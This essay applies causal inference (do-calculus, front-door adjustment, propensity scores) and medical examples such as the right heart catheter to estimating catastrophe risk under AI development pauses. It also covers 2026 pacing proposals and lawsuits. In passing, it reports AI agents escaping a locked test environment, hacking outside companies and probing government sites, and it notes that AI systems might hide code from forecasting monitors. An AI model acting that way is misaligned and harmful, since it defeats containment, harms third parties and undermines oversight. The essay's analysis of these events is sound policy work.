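P(doom | do(pause)) = Σₜ P(t | pause) × Σₚ P(doom | t, p) × P(p)

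As an example, suppose that half of all futures have a pause. The world gains substantial research time in 80% of the futures with a pause and in 20% of those without one (a chip shortage could have the same effect). The risks are:

| | Time gained | No time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 34% | 54% |
| No pause | 16% | 36% |

The plain conditional risk is 38% given a pause and 32% given none, so pausing looks harmful. To get the effect of time, average each column, since pauses happen half the time. The risk is 25% with extra time and 45% without. A pause gains time in 80% of cases, so imposing one gives 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 45% = 29%, and preventing one gives 41%. The pause lowers the risk by 12 points, and the calculation never mentions how hard alignment is. (In the model behind these numbers, alignment is hard half the time. Hard alignment raises the chance of a pause from 20% to 80% and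 adds 30 points to the risk, while extra time takes off 20 points.)

Pearl uses smoking as an example. The tobacco industry suggested that a gene might cause both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine. Data on tar in the lungs would overcome this objection, provided that smoking causes cancer only through tar.

The equivalent condition for a pause is that it affects the risk only through research time. If a pause by one country also makes its rivals race harder, or calms them, there is a second route from pause to doom. The derivation then fails at the step where rule 3 would delete do(pause), because the pause still affects the risk when research time is fixed. Suppose racing adds 15 points to the risk in every future with a pause. Imposing a pause then gives a risk of 44%, against 41% for preventing one, so the pause is harmful. But the front-door formula gives 36.5% and 48.5%, the same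 12-point benefit as before. Averaging each column spreads the harm from racing equally over both sides of the comparison, where it cancels out.

One could add racing as a second mediator, but only if nothing else links racing to the danger. Research time has a similar problem, since frightened governments might well fund more safety research whether or not they pause. The front-door criterion is therefore unlikely to be much use for judging pauses, but it does show that an intervention's effect can sometimes be estimated despite a hidden common cause.

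### If the rules fail

A quantity is "identifiable" if the graph and the probabilities of the observed variables together determine its value. Pearl suspected that his rules were enough to calculate every identifiable quantity, but in 1994 he called them only "possibly complete". In 2006 two teams independently proved that they are complete. So if no sequence of the three rules removes the do( ), no other method can remove it without assumptions that go beyond the graph.

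Huang and Valtorta started from an algorithm that they had already shown to succeed in every identifiable case, and proved that each of its steps follows from the rules and ordinary probability. Shpitser and Pearl took a similar route and also showed that every unidentifiable effect involves a pattern of hidden common causes, which they call a hedge. For any hedge, they can construct two models with the same graph and the same observable probabilities but different results for the intervention. The private test results are an example, so two people could accept that graph and agree on every probability about alarms, pauses and catastrophes, yet give different values for P(doom | do(pause)) without either making a mistake.

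These proofs apply to graphs without loops. Alarm and pause might form a loop, for instance if a pause reassures the public, which then loses interest in pausing. *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (2019) extends the three rules to graphs with loops. It is often simpler to give each year its own variables, so that this year's pause affects next year's alarm.

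### When the probabilities are one person's beliefs

Statisticians use these methods on data, but there are no data on repeated pauses in AI development. Every number in the formula is therefore somebody's judgement, which changes what the calculus can achieve.

In principle the legislator doesn't need the do-calculus. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) discusses decisions people make without data, which require only a probability distribution over outcomes for each available action. She could just state her P(doom | do(pause)). The calculus is useful because the component probabilities may be easier to judge than the overall risk, and because it can reveal that her beliefs conflict. Suppose she accepts the original graph and all the probabilities in the alarm example, but also says the risk would be 20% if she imposed a pause. The formula gives 12.5%,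 so she has to change something. The 20% might be wrong, or she might have in mind some harm from imposed pauses that her graph leaves out.

Identifiability also matters less when the probabilities are beliefs than when they are estimated from data. Someone willing to guess how likely it is that alignment is hard, and how that affects everything else, can include those guesses in the truncated factorisation and get an answer even where the three rules fail. But *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (Lattimore and Rohde, 2019) shows that when there is a hidden common cause, data can settle the observable probabilities, while inferring the effect of an intervention from them still depends on prior beliefs that no amount of observational data will correct. For pauses, hardly any of the other probabilities rest on data either, so identifiability is mainly a guide to where more evidence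 could help.

Neither the calculus nor the probabilities determine the graph, as the example of the careless developers showed. Six loop-free graphs have an arrow between every pair of alarm, pause and doom, and any set of probabilities for the three variables fits all six.

Some theorists have tried to treat the graph as part of a person's beliefs. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, prove that if someone's preferences between interventions satisfy certain axioms, she is choosing as if she had a causal model, a probability distribution and a set of values, and they work out when that model is unique. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, proves a similar result in which the axioms pick out a unique graph. This makes sense of the idea that a graph can belong to a person in the way that a degree of belief does. But an observer would have to infer the graph from the person's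 preferences between interventions, so it can't help someone who is still deciding whether to prefer a pause.

### Is intervening a kind of conditioning?

Pearl's notation suggests that do(pause) is something quite different from an ordinary condition. Hausman (2010), in *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities*, puts the contrast in a similar way: conditioning takes a probability distribution as given, and intervening changes it. But Pearl also showed in 1994 how to write an intervention as an ordinary condition on a larger graph. Add a variable F with an arrow to the pause. F has the value "idle" if nobody interferes, in which case the pause depends on the alarm as usual. It can also have the value "impose a pause", in which case there is a pause whatever the alarm. Then:

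P(doom | do(pause)) = P(doom | F = impose a pause)

Dawid's *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) shows that Rules 2 and 3 are easier to understand in these terms. Rule 2 applies when someone who knows there is a pause would learn nothing more about the outcome from hearing that it was imposed. Rule 3 applies when hearing about the intervention would tell her nothing about the outcome.

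Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, similarly argues that the two readings differ only in the evidence they use. Someone who hears that a pause "has been made true" has learned something stronger than that there is a pause, and people should condition on everything they have learned. Huber concludes that causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best expected effects, is a version of evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news. For this to work, the agent must count "I brought this about" as part of the news. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), had already argued that much of the dispute between the two theories is about whether to condition on an event or on an action that brings it about.

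Huber also makes a bolder claim, that one can calculate the effect of an intervention without specifying a causal graph. The method conditions on the pause and on every outside factor that feeds into the model, then averages over those factors. But in the models Huber uses, the outside factors determine whether there is a pause. If they lead to no pause, the probability of doom given those factors and a pause is undefined, because the condition is impossible. These are exactly the cases in which imposing a pause would make a difference. Huber acknowledges that conditional probabilities can be undefined in this way and says that one can then consult the causal model, but that seems to bring back the assumption the method was meant to avoid.

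Dawid accepts the extra variable but denies that it is random. He treats F as a label for which of several distributions applies, with no probability of its own. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) likewise treats it as a parameter. The calculation comes out the same, since Pearl's version works for any probability assigned to F.

Dawid's distinction between the treatment a patient was heading for and the treatment the patient actually gets is more useful here. Some worlds are heading for a pause anyway, and a legislator can impose one on the others too. In the alarm example, the risk is 25.9% in worlds that were heading for a pause, which is the evidential figure. If she imposes a pause on the other worlds, the risk there is 8.8%, and the average over all worlds is 12.5%, the interventional figure. So P(doom | pause) describes the worlds in which her decision makes no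 difference. The two readings agree if the risk under an imposed pause doesn't depend on whether the world was already heading for one. Dawid calls this condition ignorability and points out that observational data cannot test it, because they never include a pause in a world that wasn't heading for one.

Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* that the dispute over whether causal reasoning needs its own notation is mostly about words. Their example is a survey of people with headaches, in which those with worse headaches take more aspirin. To find the effect of assigning a dose, they write a single probability model that covers both the people surveyed and an imaginary group whose doses someone else chooses, and assume that aspirin works the same way in both. They can then calculate the effect with ordinary probability,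 using do( ) as a convenient shorthand. They expect this to make causal problems more accessible to people who already know probability, but someone still has to decide what the two groups have in common, which is the same information that the arrows in a graph provide.

The variable F must also have no causes in common with the outcome. A real law imposing a pause usually has causes, and an alarm may be one of them. If so, there is an arrow from alarm to F, and someone who hears that a legislature has imposed a pause should become more worried about AI, just as she would if the companies had stopped by themselves. A pause can therefore be imposed deliberately without being an intervention in Pearl's sense.

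## What exactly is being imposed when someone says "pause"?

Even if nothing alarming prompted a legislator's decision, P(doom | do(pause)) has no single value until she specifies what she would impose. A court order against five American companies and a worldwide treaty would both count as pauses, but they would hardly leave the same risk. She has to specify at least whom the pause binds, when it starts, how long it lasts, what work it halts and how she would enforce it.

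Events in 2026 show how loosely people use the word "pause". According to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI revealed in July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this forced it to pause training. In September the company halted training again, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes its promise to resume only when confident of having "additional safeguards". In this case one company stopped training for as long as it chose, while its competitors were free to continue. Anyone who had stated "the risk given a pause" a year earlier was probably thinking of something bigger, but the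 phrase could also describe what OpenAI did.

### One label, several treatments

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical treatments, and they remove it by assuming "consistency", which means that a person who received a treatment has the outcome she would have had if someone had assigned it to her. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2020) uses breastfeeding to show how this assumption can fail. Mothers who start breastfeeding differ in how long they continue and whether they supplement it. If a programme got every mother to start, the mix of durations and types could change, and the babies might not weigh the same at three months as the babies of mothers who chose to start.

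If the versions of a treatment have different effects, a person may not have a single outcome under that treatment, as *Extending the sufficient component cause model* (2012) explains. A study then compares "different treatments under the same label", as *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2026) puts it. The versions can differ, however, as long as the differences have no meaningful effect on the outcome, according to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025), which cites the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán on this point. A legislator can therefore leave out details of a pause that wouldn't change the risk, although identifying those details requires a judgement about causes.

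The alarm example treated every pause as the same. Suppose instead that three-quarters of pauses, in alarmed and calm worlds alike, bind every major developer, and the rest bind only the most careful companies. The numbers below are invented, but they average out to the 30% and 5% used before:

| | Risk after an alarm | Risk without one | Risk if imposed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for all major developers | 22% | 3% | 8.7% |
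| Pause for careful companies only | 54% | 11% | 23.9% |
| No pause | 50% | 10% | 22.0% |

The earlier 12.5% figure is the average of 8.7% and 23.9%, weighted by how common each kind of pause is. A legislator would face that risk only if she chose the kind of pause at random, in those proportions. If she can bind only the careful companies, a pause slightly raises the risk, and a forecaster who tells her "12.5% given a pause" misleads her, even though the figure is interventional.

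The evidential reading weights each kind of pause by how likely a person thinks it is. The interventional reading, do(pause), doesn't provide these weights, so she must specify which kind of pause she means.

Not pausing also has several versions, since a world without a pause might have strict safety rules or none. The 22% therefore also needs a description of what happens instead of a pause. In medicine, by contrast, going without treatment often has only one version. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* (2026) points out that donated livers vary in quality, so a transplant has several versions, whereas going without one doesn't vary.

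Epidemiologists usually add a second assumption, that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. It fails for contagious diseases. It also fails for AI companies, because the effect of a pause at OpenAI depends on what Anthropic and Google do. One solution is to treat the whole world as a single patient. The description of the pause then has to include what the other companies are doing.

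### Changing only the pace

An intervention in Pearl's sense must also affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. For example, someone testing whether a barometer's needle causes storms may push the needle down, but not with a device that also changes the air pressure.

Real pauses rarely meet this condition. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that when OpenAI slowed its training in the summer, it also shifted resources towards safety. If the risk fell afterwards, the extra safety work might explain the entire drop, and the company could have done that work without slowing its training.

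A legislator voting on a bill can accept this, because she is choosing the whole package and wants to know the risk under it. But someone who asks whether slower development is safer wants to know the effect of pace alone. It would be a mistake to use a figure for the package to defend a halt alone, or to dismiss a package because a halt alone does little.

### The routes proposed in 2026

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter does not ask for a pause. Its central sentence, quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), calls for an international effort on both "technical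 and governance tools". On a causal graph, granting this request would not set the pause to "yes", but it would make a later pause more likely, and probably more effective, because inspectors could check that everyone had stopped. The tools might also reduce the risk without any pause if they helped governments see what companies were doing, or could raise it if companies took more chances because they expected to be able to stop in time.

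In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation that would require a company that develops a much more capable model to wait before using it to help build later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.

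Amodei says in the same essay that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". But if "pause" includes any marked slowing, a long enough wait would count as one. Two forecasters who define "pause" differently could therefore agree about what Congress will do and still disagree about the chance of a pause. The wait is only one of five principles. The others cover risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and the pace of frontier development more generally. If Congress passed all five and the risk fell, nobody could attribute the drop to the wait without estimating how much the evaluators and auditors had contributed.

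The length of a halt is a poor guide to how much it delays AI progress, since a two-week restriction on using new models may cause several times as much delay as a six-week halt to one kind of training. Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project forecasters, compares three measures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In his group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days before new models can be used delays fully automated AI research by about two months, and delays AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A 14-day wait delays the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) by six weeks while other research continues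 delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds it hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes, for illustration, that six more generations of models would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days.

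In the lawsuit of 12 November, four nonprofits ask for something much closer to a halt. They want a California court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best at the time of filing. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems conduct or direct research on stronger ones. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling as of 13 November.

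An injunction would bind five groups of companies but no other developers. It would also change more than the pace of development. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's property. A judge who agreed might encourage other lawsuits and frighten investors.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July escape and argues that the companies cannot control their systems. If the plaintiffs won on that argument rather than on a procedural point, outsiders should take the ruling as some evidence of danger.

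The legal route also affects what companies may do. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A slowdown that a court could order might therefore be unlawful if the companies arranged it among themselves.

A treaty could bind the most developers, but it would take the longest to arrange. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to compete, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. This plan has two pauses with different terms, and the first would affect the risk partly by changing the chance of the second. A treaty would probably also bring inspections and better relations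 between rival governments, which might prevent a catastrophe even if development slowed very little.

The last route is a halt after a disaster. A frightened government might act within days, bind whichever companies it could reach and set no terms for resuming. The disaster would also affect the later risk directly, since engineers might learn from it how such systems fail, or it might damage the institutions that would have to manage the next disaster. P(doom | do(halt)) isn't conditioned on the disaster having happened, so anyone who wants the risk after a disaster and a halt has to add the disaster to the condition.

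### Who takes the lead?

A common objection is that a pause would let less careful developers take the lead. Condon quotes President Trump, who said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Axios describes US companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that all slow down but loses out if it slows down alone.

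The objection is strongest against a voluntary halt by one careful company. A law that bound every American developer would not change their ranking but would let Chinese companies catch up. The objection would mostly not apply to a treaty that bound both countries, provided that inspectors could detect cheating. A pause that bound only careless companies could even move more careful ones ahead. Florida's attorney general has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without third-party approval (Downing, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). Whether that would help or harm depends on whether OpenAI is more careful than the companies that would overtake it.

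The length of a pause also matters, because a country that pauses for less time than its lead will still be ahead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), summarises Amodei as replying that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that America has other ways to restrain China. Lifland accepts that the lead leaves room for a short delay but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead would last. They disagree more about how much time safety research needs than about China. A domestic slowdown may be enough if Amodei is right about that time, but only an international one will be enough if Lifland is right.

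### Pausing only on evidence

So far the legislator has chosen between pausing and not pausing. She could also pass a rule that requires a pause only if certain evidence appears.

In a 2023 debate about pausing, supporters of such rules proposed that a company should stop once its systems reached a set level of danger in standard tests, and resume only after showing that the danger would not arise. They argued that a later pause would give safety researchers more powerful models to study, and might last longer because stronger evidence should make people more willing to stop. People who would oppose a blanket ban might also accept a ban on building systems that tests show to be very dangerous. The supporters admitted that a blanket ban is harder to game and less likely to come too late. Others replied that international agreements take years, so governments would need to start well before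 the tests gave a warning.

In the alarm example, a law that allows a pause only after an alarm, and then requires one, leaves a risk of 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 16%. The table compares it with the two simpler rules:

| Rule | Share of worlds with a pause | Risk of catastrophe | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0% | 22.0% | none |
| Pause only after an alarm | 30% | 16.0% | 6.0 points |
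| Always pause | 100% | 12.5% | 9.5 points |

The middle rule achieves 6 of the 9.5 points of risk reduction, nearly two-thirds, while pausing in fewer than a third of worlds, because a pause removes 20 points of risk in an alarmed world and only 5 in a calm one.

Always pausing has the lowest risk, so the case for the middle rule depends on how much harm a pause does through effects such as delayed medicines and lost income. Suppose we measure that harm as the number of points of catastrophe risk that would be equally bad. If it is less than 5 points, a pause is worthwhile even in calm worlds, and the legislator should always pause. If it is more than 20, she should never pause. Between 5 and 20, the middle rule is best.

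The 16% figure holds only if the alarm always sounds in time. Suppose that in a third of the worlds that should have had an alarm, it comes too late or somebody hides the evidence. The law then does nothing in those worlds, and the risk rises to 18%, so the law achieves only 4 of the 9.5 points. The law could even encourage companies to hide evidence, since a company that knows an alarm will stop its work has a reason to keep alarming results quiet.

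Alarms may also become less reliable as AI improves. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks companies may need to slow down as automated research advances and monitoring gets less reliable. With less reliable monitoring, the absence of an alarm would be weaker evidence of safety, and a rule triggered by alarms would lose some of its advantage.

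### Forecasts as the trigger

The economist Jason Abaluck thinks that tests of what a system can already do may reveal dangers too late, so in June he proposed using forecasts instead, in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). A government agency, or an outside body working for it, would build a set of AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every leading company's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would independently estimate the probability of particular dangerous events, such as a biological disaster, over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. If the estimates rose too high, regulators would intervene, most naturally by imposing a pause. Work would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

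Abaluck does not set the threshold, though he says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would call for immediate action. He also wants evidence first that the systems forecast well compared with humans. By his analysis, the best language models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but not as well as the best human forecasters. To deter companies from hiding information, he proposes escalating penalties, including large fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal liability. But he doubts that anyone can entirely prevent AI systems from hiding code from the forecasters.

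A forecast that triggers a response has a logical problem if it must also account for that response. Suppose that in an alarmed world the risk is 50% without a pause and 30% with one, and that the law requires a pause whenever the forecast exceeds 40%. Any forecast above 40% leads to a pause, which makes the risk 30%. Any other forecast leads to no pause, and the risk is 50%. No forecast of what will actually happen can therefore be correct.

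Abaluck avoids this by having the systems forecast what will happen if "current/planned R&D" continues. The estimate excludes the regulators' pause, so a forecast of 50% remains correct about what would happen if R&D continued, even though the forecast causes a pause.

But "if the work continues", like "if there is a pause", has both an evidential and an interventional reading. In the alarm example, the risk is 16.1% in worlds where no pause happens and 22% if someone prevents a pause. Regulators with a 20% threshold would act on the second figure but not the first. Giving the systems inside information reduces the problem but doesn't remove it if the people deciding whether to continue know something that isn't in the files.

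Careful wording doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Abaluck gives an example in which every date and number is fixed. The condition is that OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The outcome is an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause. But OpenAI might leave out the safeguards because private tests had shown the model to be useless to a weapon-maker. An evidential forecast would allow for that possibility and could be reassuringly low. A regulator deciding whether to require the safeguards should ask what would happen without them, regardless of what the tests found.

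The rule for resuming has the same weakness. Suppose engineers have a 50% chance of fixing a dangerous fault during the pause. Resuming carries a 5% risk if they fix it and a 45% risk if they don't, and regulators will allow work to resume only if an audit finds the fault fixed. The risk given that work resumes is then 5%, and a forecaster could correctly say so before the audit begins. If regulators skipped the audit because of that forecast and let work resume, the risk would be 25%.

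Abaluck accepts that "forecasts of counterfactuals", meaning interventional forecasts of how the risk would change under different regulations, are in principle more relevant to decisions. He prefers forecasts of the risk from carrying on because the others would depend heavily on the details of each regulation, and he thinks a high figure at least shows that some action is needed. That is reasonable if regulators have a good range of responses, but his default response is a pause, and a high risk from carrying on doesn't show that a particular pause would lower it. In the table of two kinds of pause, the risk from carrying on is 22%, so a regulator with a 20% threshold would impose a pause, but if the regulator could bind only the careful companies, the risk would rise to 23.9%.

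## How does medicine judge treatments that are given to the sickest?

Doctors often treat patients because they are in danger, which can make a treatment look harmful. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, insulin can look as if it causes heart attacks because doctors often prescribe it late in the course of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high. Epidemiologists call this bias "confounding by indication" because the reason for giving the treatment, its "indication", is also a reason to expect a bad outcome. Similarly, an alarm that leads to an AI pause is both a reason to pause and a reason to expect a catastrophe.

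The epidemiologist Olli Miettinen argued in 1983 that studies of a treatment's intended effects need randomisation. *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science* makes the argument by contrasting these with side effects. Doctors give more treatment to patients with a worse outlook, so it is hard to separate a treatment's intended effect from the reasons for giving it. Unexpected side effects don't have this problem. A doctor can't predict that a patient who has never taken penicillin will get a rash from ampicillin, a related antibiotic, so the risk of a rash doesn't influence the prescription. For such effects, ordinary patient records can be as reliable as a trial. A lower risk of catastrophe is the intended effect of a pause, so it is hard to separate from the reasons for pausing.

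### Why doctors' reasons are hard to measure

Some confounders, such as age, are in every patient's file. But *Confounding and indication for treatment in evaluation of drug treatment for hypertension* points out that a sensible doctor treats the neediest patients first. Researchers therefore also need to know how much danger the doctor thought each patient was in, and doctors often don't write this down. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* (Vart, 2026) lists several influences on treatment that most databases lack, including frailty, the patient's preferences and the doctor's tolerance for risk. The facts that doctors do record can also be incomplete or wrong. At one New York hospital, 36% of smoking records were marked "unknown", and 55% of patients had implausible changes, such as from "current smoker" to "never smoker".

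Researchers try to correct for this with scores that estimate how ill each patient was. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, simulated studies of intensive care to find out how good such a score has to be. The simulated treatment had no effect on deaths, and the sickest patients were about twice as likely to receive it as the least sick. They then adjusted for a severity score that, given a patient who died and one who survived, rated the one who died as sicker about 70% of the time. About half of the simulated studies of 1,000 patients wrongly found the treatment harmful. That share rose to nearly 90% when the sickest patients were about five times as likely to get the treatment.

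Larger studies made the problem worse. With 10,000 patients, the share of studies that wrongly found harm rose quickly to 100% as the score became less accurate. More patients reduce random error but not the bias, so researchers become more confident in the wrong answer. Asking more forecasters for P(doom | pause) has the same drawback for anyone who wants to know the effect of imposing a pause.

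### The right heart catheter

Doctors can monitor a critically ill patient by passing a thin tube through a large vein and the right side of the heart into the artery that leads to the lungs. The tube measures pressure and blood flow, which helps them choose treatments. A version that doctors could insert at the bedside appeared in 1970. *Obituary*, a history of the device, reports that by the 1980s doctors were using it in 20% to 40% of seriously ill hospital patients, although nobody had established that it was safe or beneficial. One doctor, Eugene Robin, called for a moratorium.

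An early attempt at a randomised trial failed to recruit enough patients. *A Randomized Control Trial of Right-Heart Catheterization in Critically Ill Patients* reports that only 33 of 148 potentially eligible patients took part. Another 52 were left out because their doctors thought it would be unethical not to use the catheter. Ten of the 16 patients assigned to the catheter died, as did 9 of the 17 assigned to go without it. The trial was far too small to show whether the catheter helped.

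Connors, Speroff and colleagues (1996), in *The effectiveness of right heart catheterization in the initial care*, therefore compared patients whose doctors had decided whether to use a catheter. Of 5,735 critically ill adults at five American teaching hospitals, 2,184 had a catheter inserted within a day, and these patients were clearly sicker. Hirano and Imbens (2001), in *Estimation of Causal Effects using Propensity Score Weighting*, report that the catheterised patients had a mean blood pressure of 68, compared with 85 for the others, and that 32% had organ failure with sepsis as their main illness, compared with 14%. But some differences went the other way. For example, only 7% of the catheterised patients had an order not to resuscitate them, compared with 14% of the rest.

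Connors and colleagues dealt with this unusually carefully. *Implementing TMLE in the presence of a continuous outcome* notes that a panel of seven specialists chose which facts to take into account. The researchers used these to estimate each patient's chance of getting a catheter, then compared patients who had similar chances but different treatment. The odds of dying within 30 days were 1.24 times as high with a catheter (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.49). The researchers found no group of patients whom the catheter seemed to help. Hirano and Imbens reanalysed the data and found that 30-day survival was 7.4 percentage points lower with a catheter before adjustment, and about 6 points lower after adjusting for 72 variables.

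Randomised trials did not confirm the harm. The largest British one, PAC-Man, assigned 1,041 patients in 65 intensive care units to treatment with or without a catheter. *Assessment of the clinical effectiveness of pulmonary artery catheters* (2005) reports that 68% died in hospital with it and 66% without it, a difference chance could easily explain. *Pulmonary artery catheters for adult patients in intensive care* (Rajaram, Desai and colleagues, 2013) combined 13 trials with 5,686 patients, about as many as Connors and colleagues had. Among general intensive care patients, the risk of death was 1.02 times as high with a catheter (0.96 to 1.09).

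The trials do not clearly refute the earlier study. An odds ratio of 1.24 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly 1.11 when deaths are this common, and the confidence intervals overlap. The patients also differed, since trials can include only people whose doctors are willing to have the treatment assigned at random. But unrecorded severity is a likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

Statisticians have since tried to correct for this hidden severity using "proxies", measurements that reflect it indirectly, such as blood tests. *Regression-based proximal causal inference for right-censored time-to-event data* (2024) found a smaller harm than other methods did. *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020) found a larger one. *Causal Survival Forests with Negative Controls* (2026) estimates that the catheter lowers 30-day survival by 4.3 points. All three used the same patients,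 so they disagree because of their methods and assumptions. None of them matched the trials, which found roughly no effect.

### Hormone therapy

Observational studies of hormone therapy after the menopause had the opposite bias. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis of many such studies, in which women who took combined oestrogen and progestin had about a third less coronary heart disease than women who didn't. The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women to the combination or a placebo. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports that the rate of coronary heart disease was 1.29 times as high on hormones as on placebo (1.02 to 1.63).

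A common explanation is healthy-user bias, meaning that the women who chose hormones were already healthier. Competent societies can make a pause look better than it is in a similar way. Vart instead blames a timing mistake. The early studies started counting when women joined the study rather than when they first took hormones, so they missed women who had heart attacks soon after starting hormones. When researchers reanalysed observational data with the timing corrected, the results agreed with the trial. Both explanations could be partly right.

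Forecasters can easily make the timing mistake when they estimate the risk given a pause. Suppose a pause has no effect, and the risk of catastrophe is 2% a year for ten years, or 18.3% in total. A catastrophe in the first five years would cut the pause short, so conditioning on "a pause that lasts five years" rules those catastrophes out and leaves a ten-year risk of only 9.6%. The useless pause appears to roughly halve the risk, even if nothing about the world influences who pauses. To avoid this, the forecaster should count from the day the pause starts and include pauses cut short by catastrophe.

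### Remedies and their assumptions

Randomisation is the most reliable remedy because it breaks the link between a patient's outlook and the treatment, just as tossing a coin to decide on a pause would break the link between alarms and pauses. A randomised trial needs enough patients for chance differences to even out, and doctors who will accept the random assignment. If the outcome is a matter of judgement, such as pain, the trial may also require that nobody knows who got which treatment.

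When treatment isn't randomised, researchers often use propensity scores, as Connors and colleagues did. A propensity score is a patient's estimated chance of getting the treatment, given everything on record. Researchers can match treated and untreated patients with similar scores, or give more weight to patients who got a treatment that was unlikely for them. In the alarm example, the score is the chance of a pause, which is 60% in alarmed worlds and 5% in calm ones. Dividing by these scores makes the 720 alarmed futures with a pause count as 1,200, and the 140 calm ones as 2,800. Alarmed worlds then have their proper weight of 30%, and the risk with a pause is 12.5%, the same as the adjustment formula gives.

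This works only if the score includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Hirano and Imbens call this a very strong assumption that nobody can test. As with the adjustment formula, every kind of patient must also have some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it.

Another remedy is to compare a treatment with a different treatment for the same illness. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* explains that this comparison reduces confounding by indication because both groups needed treatment for similar reasons. The comparison assumes that doctors don't save one of the two drugs for sicker patients, and Vart gives a diabetes example in which they do. For AI, a forecaster could compare a pause with another drastic response to an alarm, such as emergency inspections of every leading company. Alarmed governments might choose either,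 so this comparison would be fairer than one between a pause and business as usual. But it would show only which response was better, not whether either was better than doing nothing.

An instrumental variable influences who gets a treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose two hospitals admit the same kinds of patients, but one catheterises 60% of them and the other 20%. If 34% die at the first hospital and 32% at the second, then 40 extra catheters per 100 patients lead to 2 extra deaths, or 5 extra deaths per 100 catheters. This method fails if the hospitals differ in any other way that affects deaths, such as the quality of their nursing. The estimate also applies only to patients whose treatment depended on which hospital they went to, unless the catheter affects everyone equally. A court ruling on a procedural point might serve as an instrument for a pause, but one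 ruling wouldn't provide enough data.

Hirano and Imbens argue that researchers who don't assume they have recorded all the confounders must make some other untestable assumption, which is often harder to justify.

### Imitating a trial

In 2016, Miguel Hernán and James Robins proposed a more general remedy called target trial emulation. *Implementation of the trial emulation approach in medical research* describes its three steps. Researchers state a causal question, write the protocol of the randomised trial they would run if they could, and explain how they will imitate each part with the data they have. The protocol covers who is eligible, which treatments the trial compares, how patients are assigned, when follow-up starts and ends, which outcome counts, and how the researchers will analyse the results.

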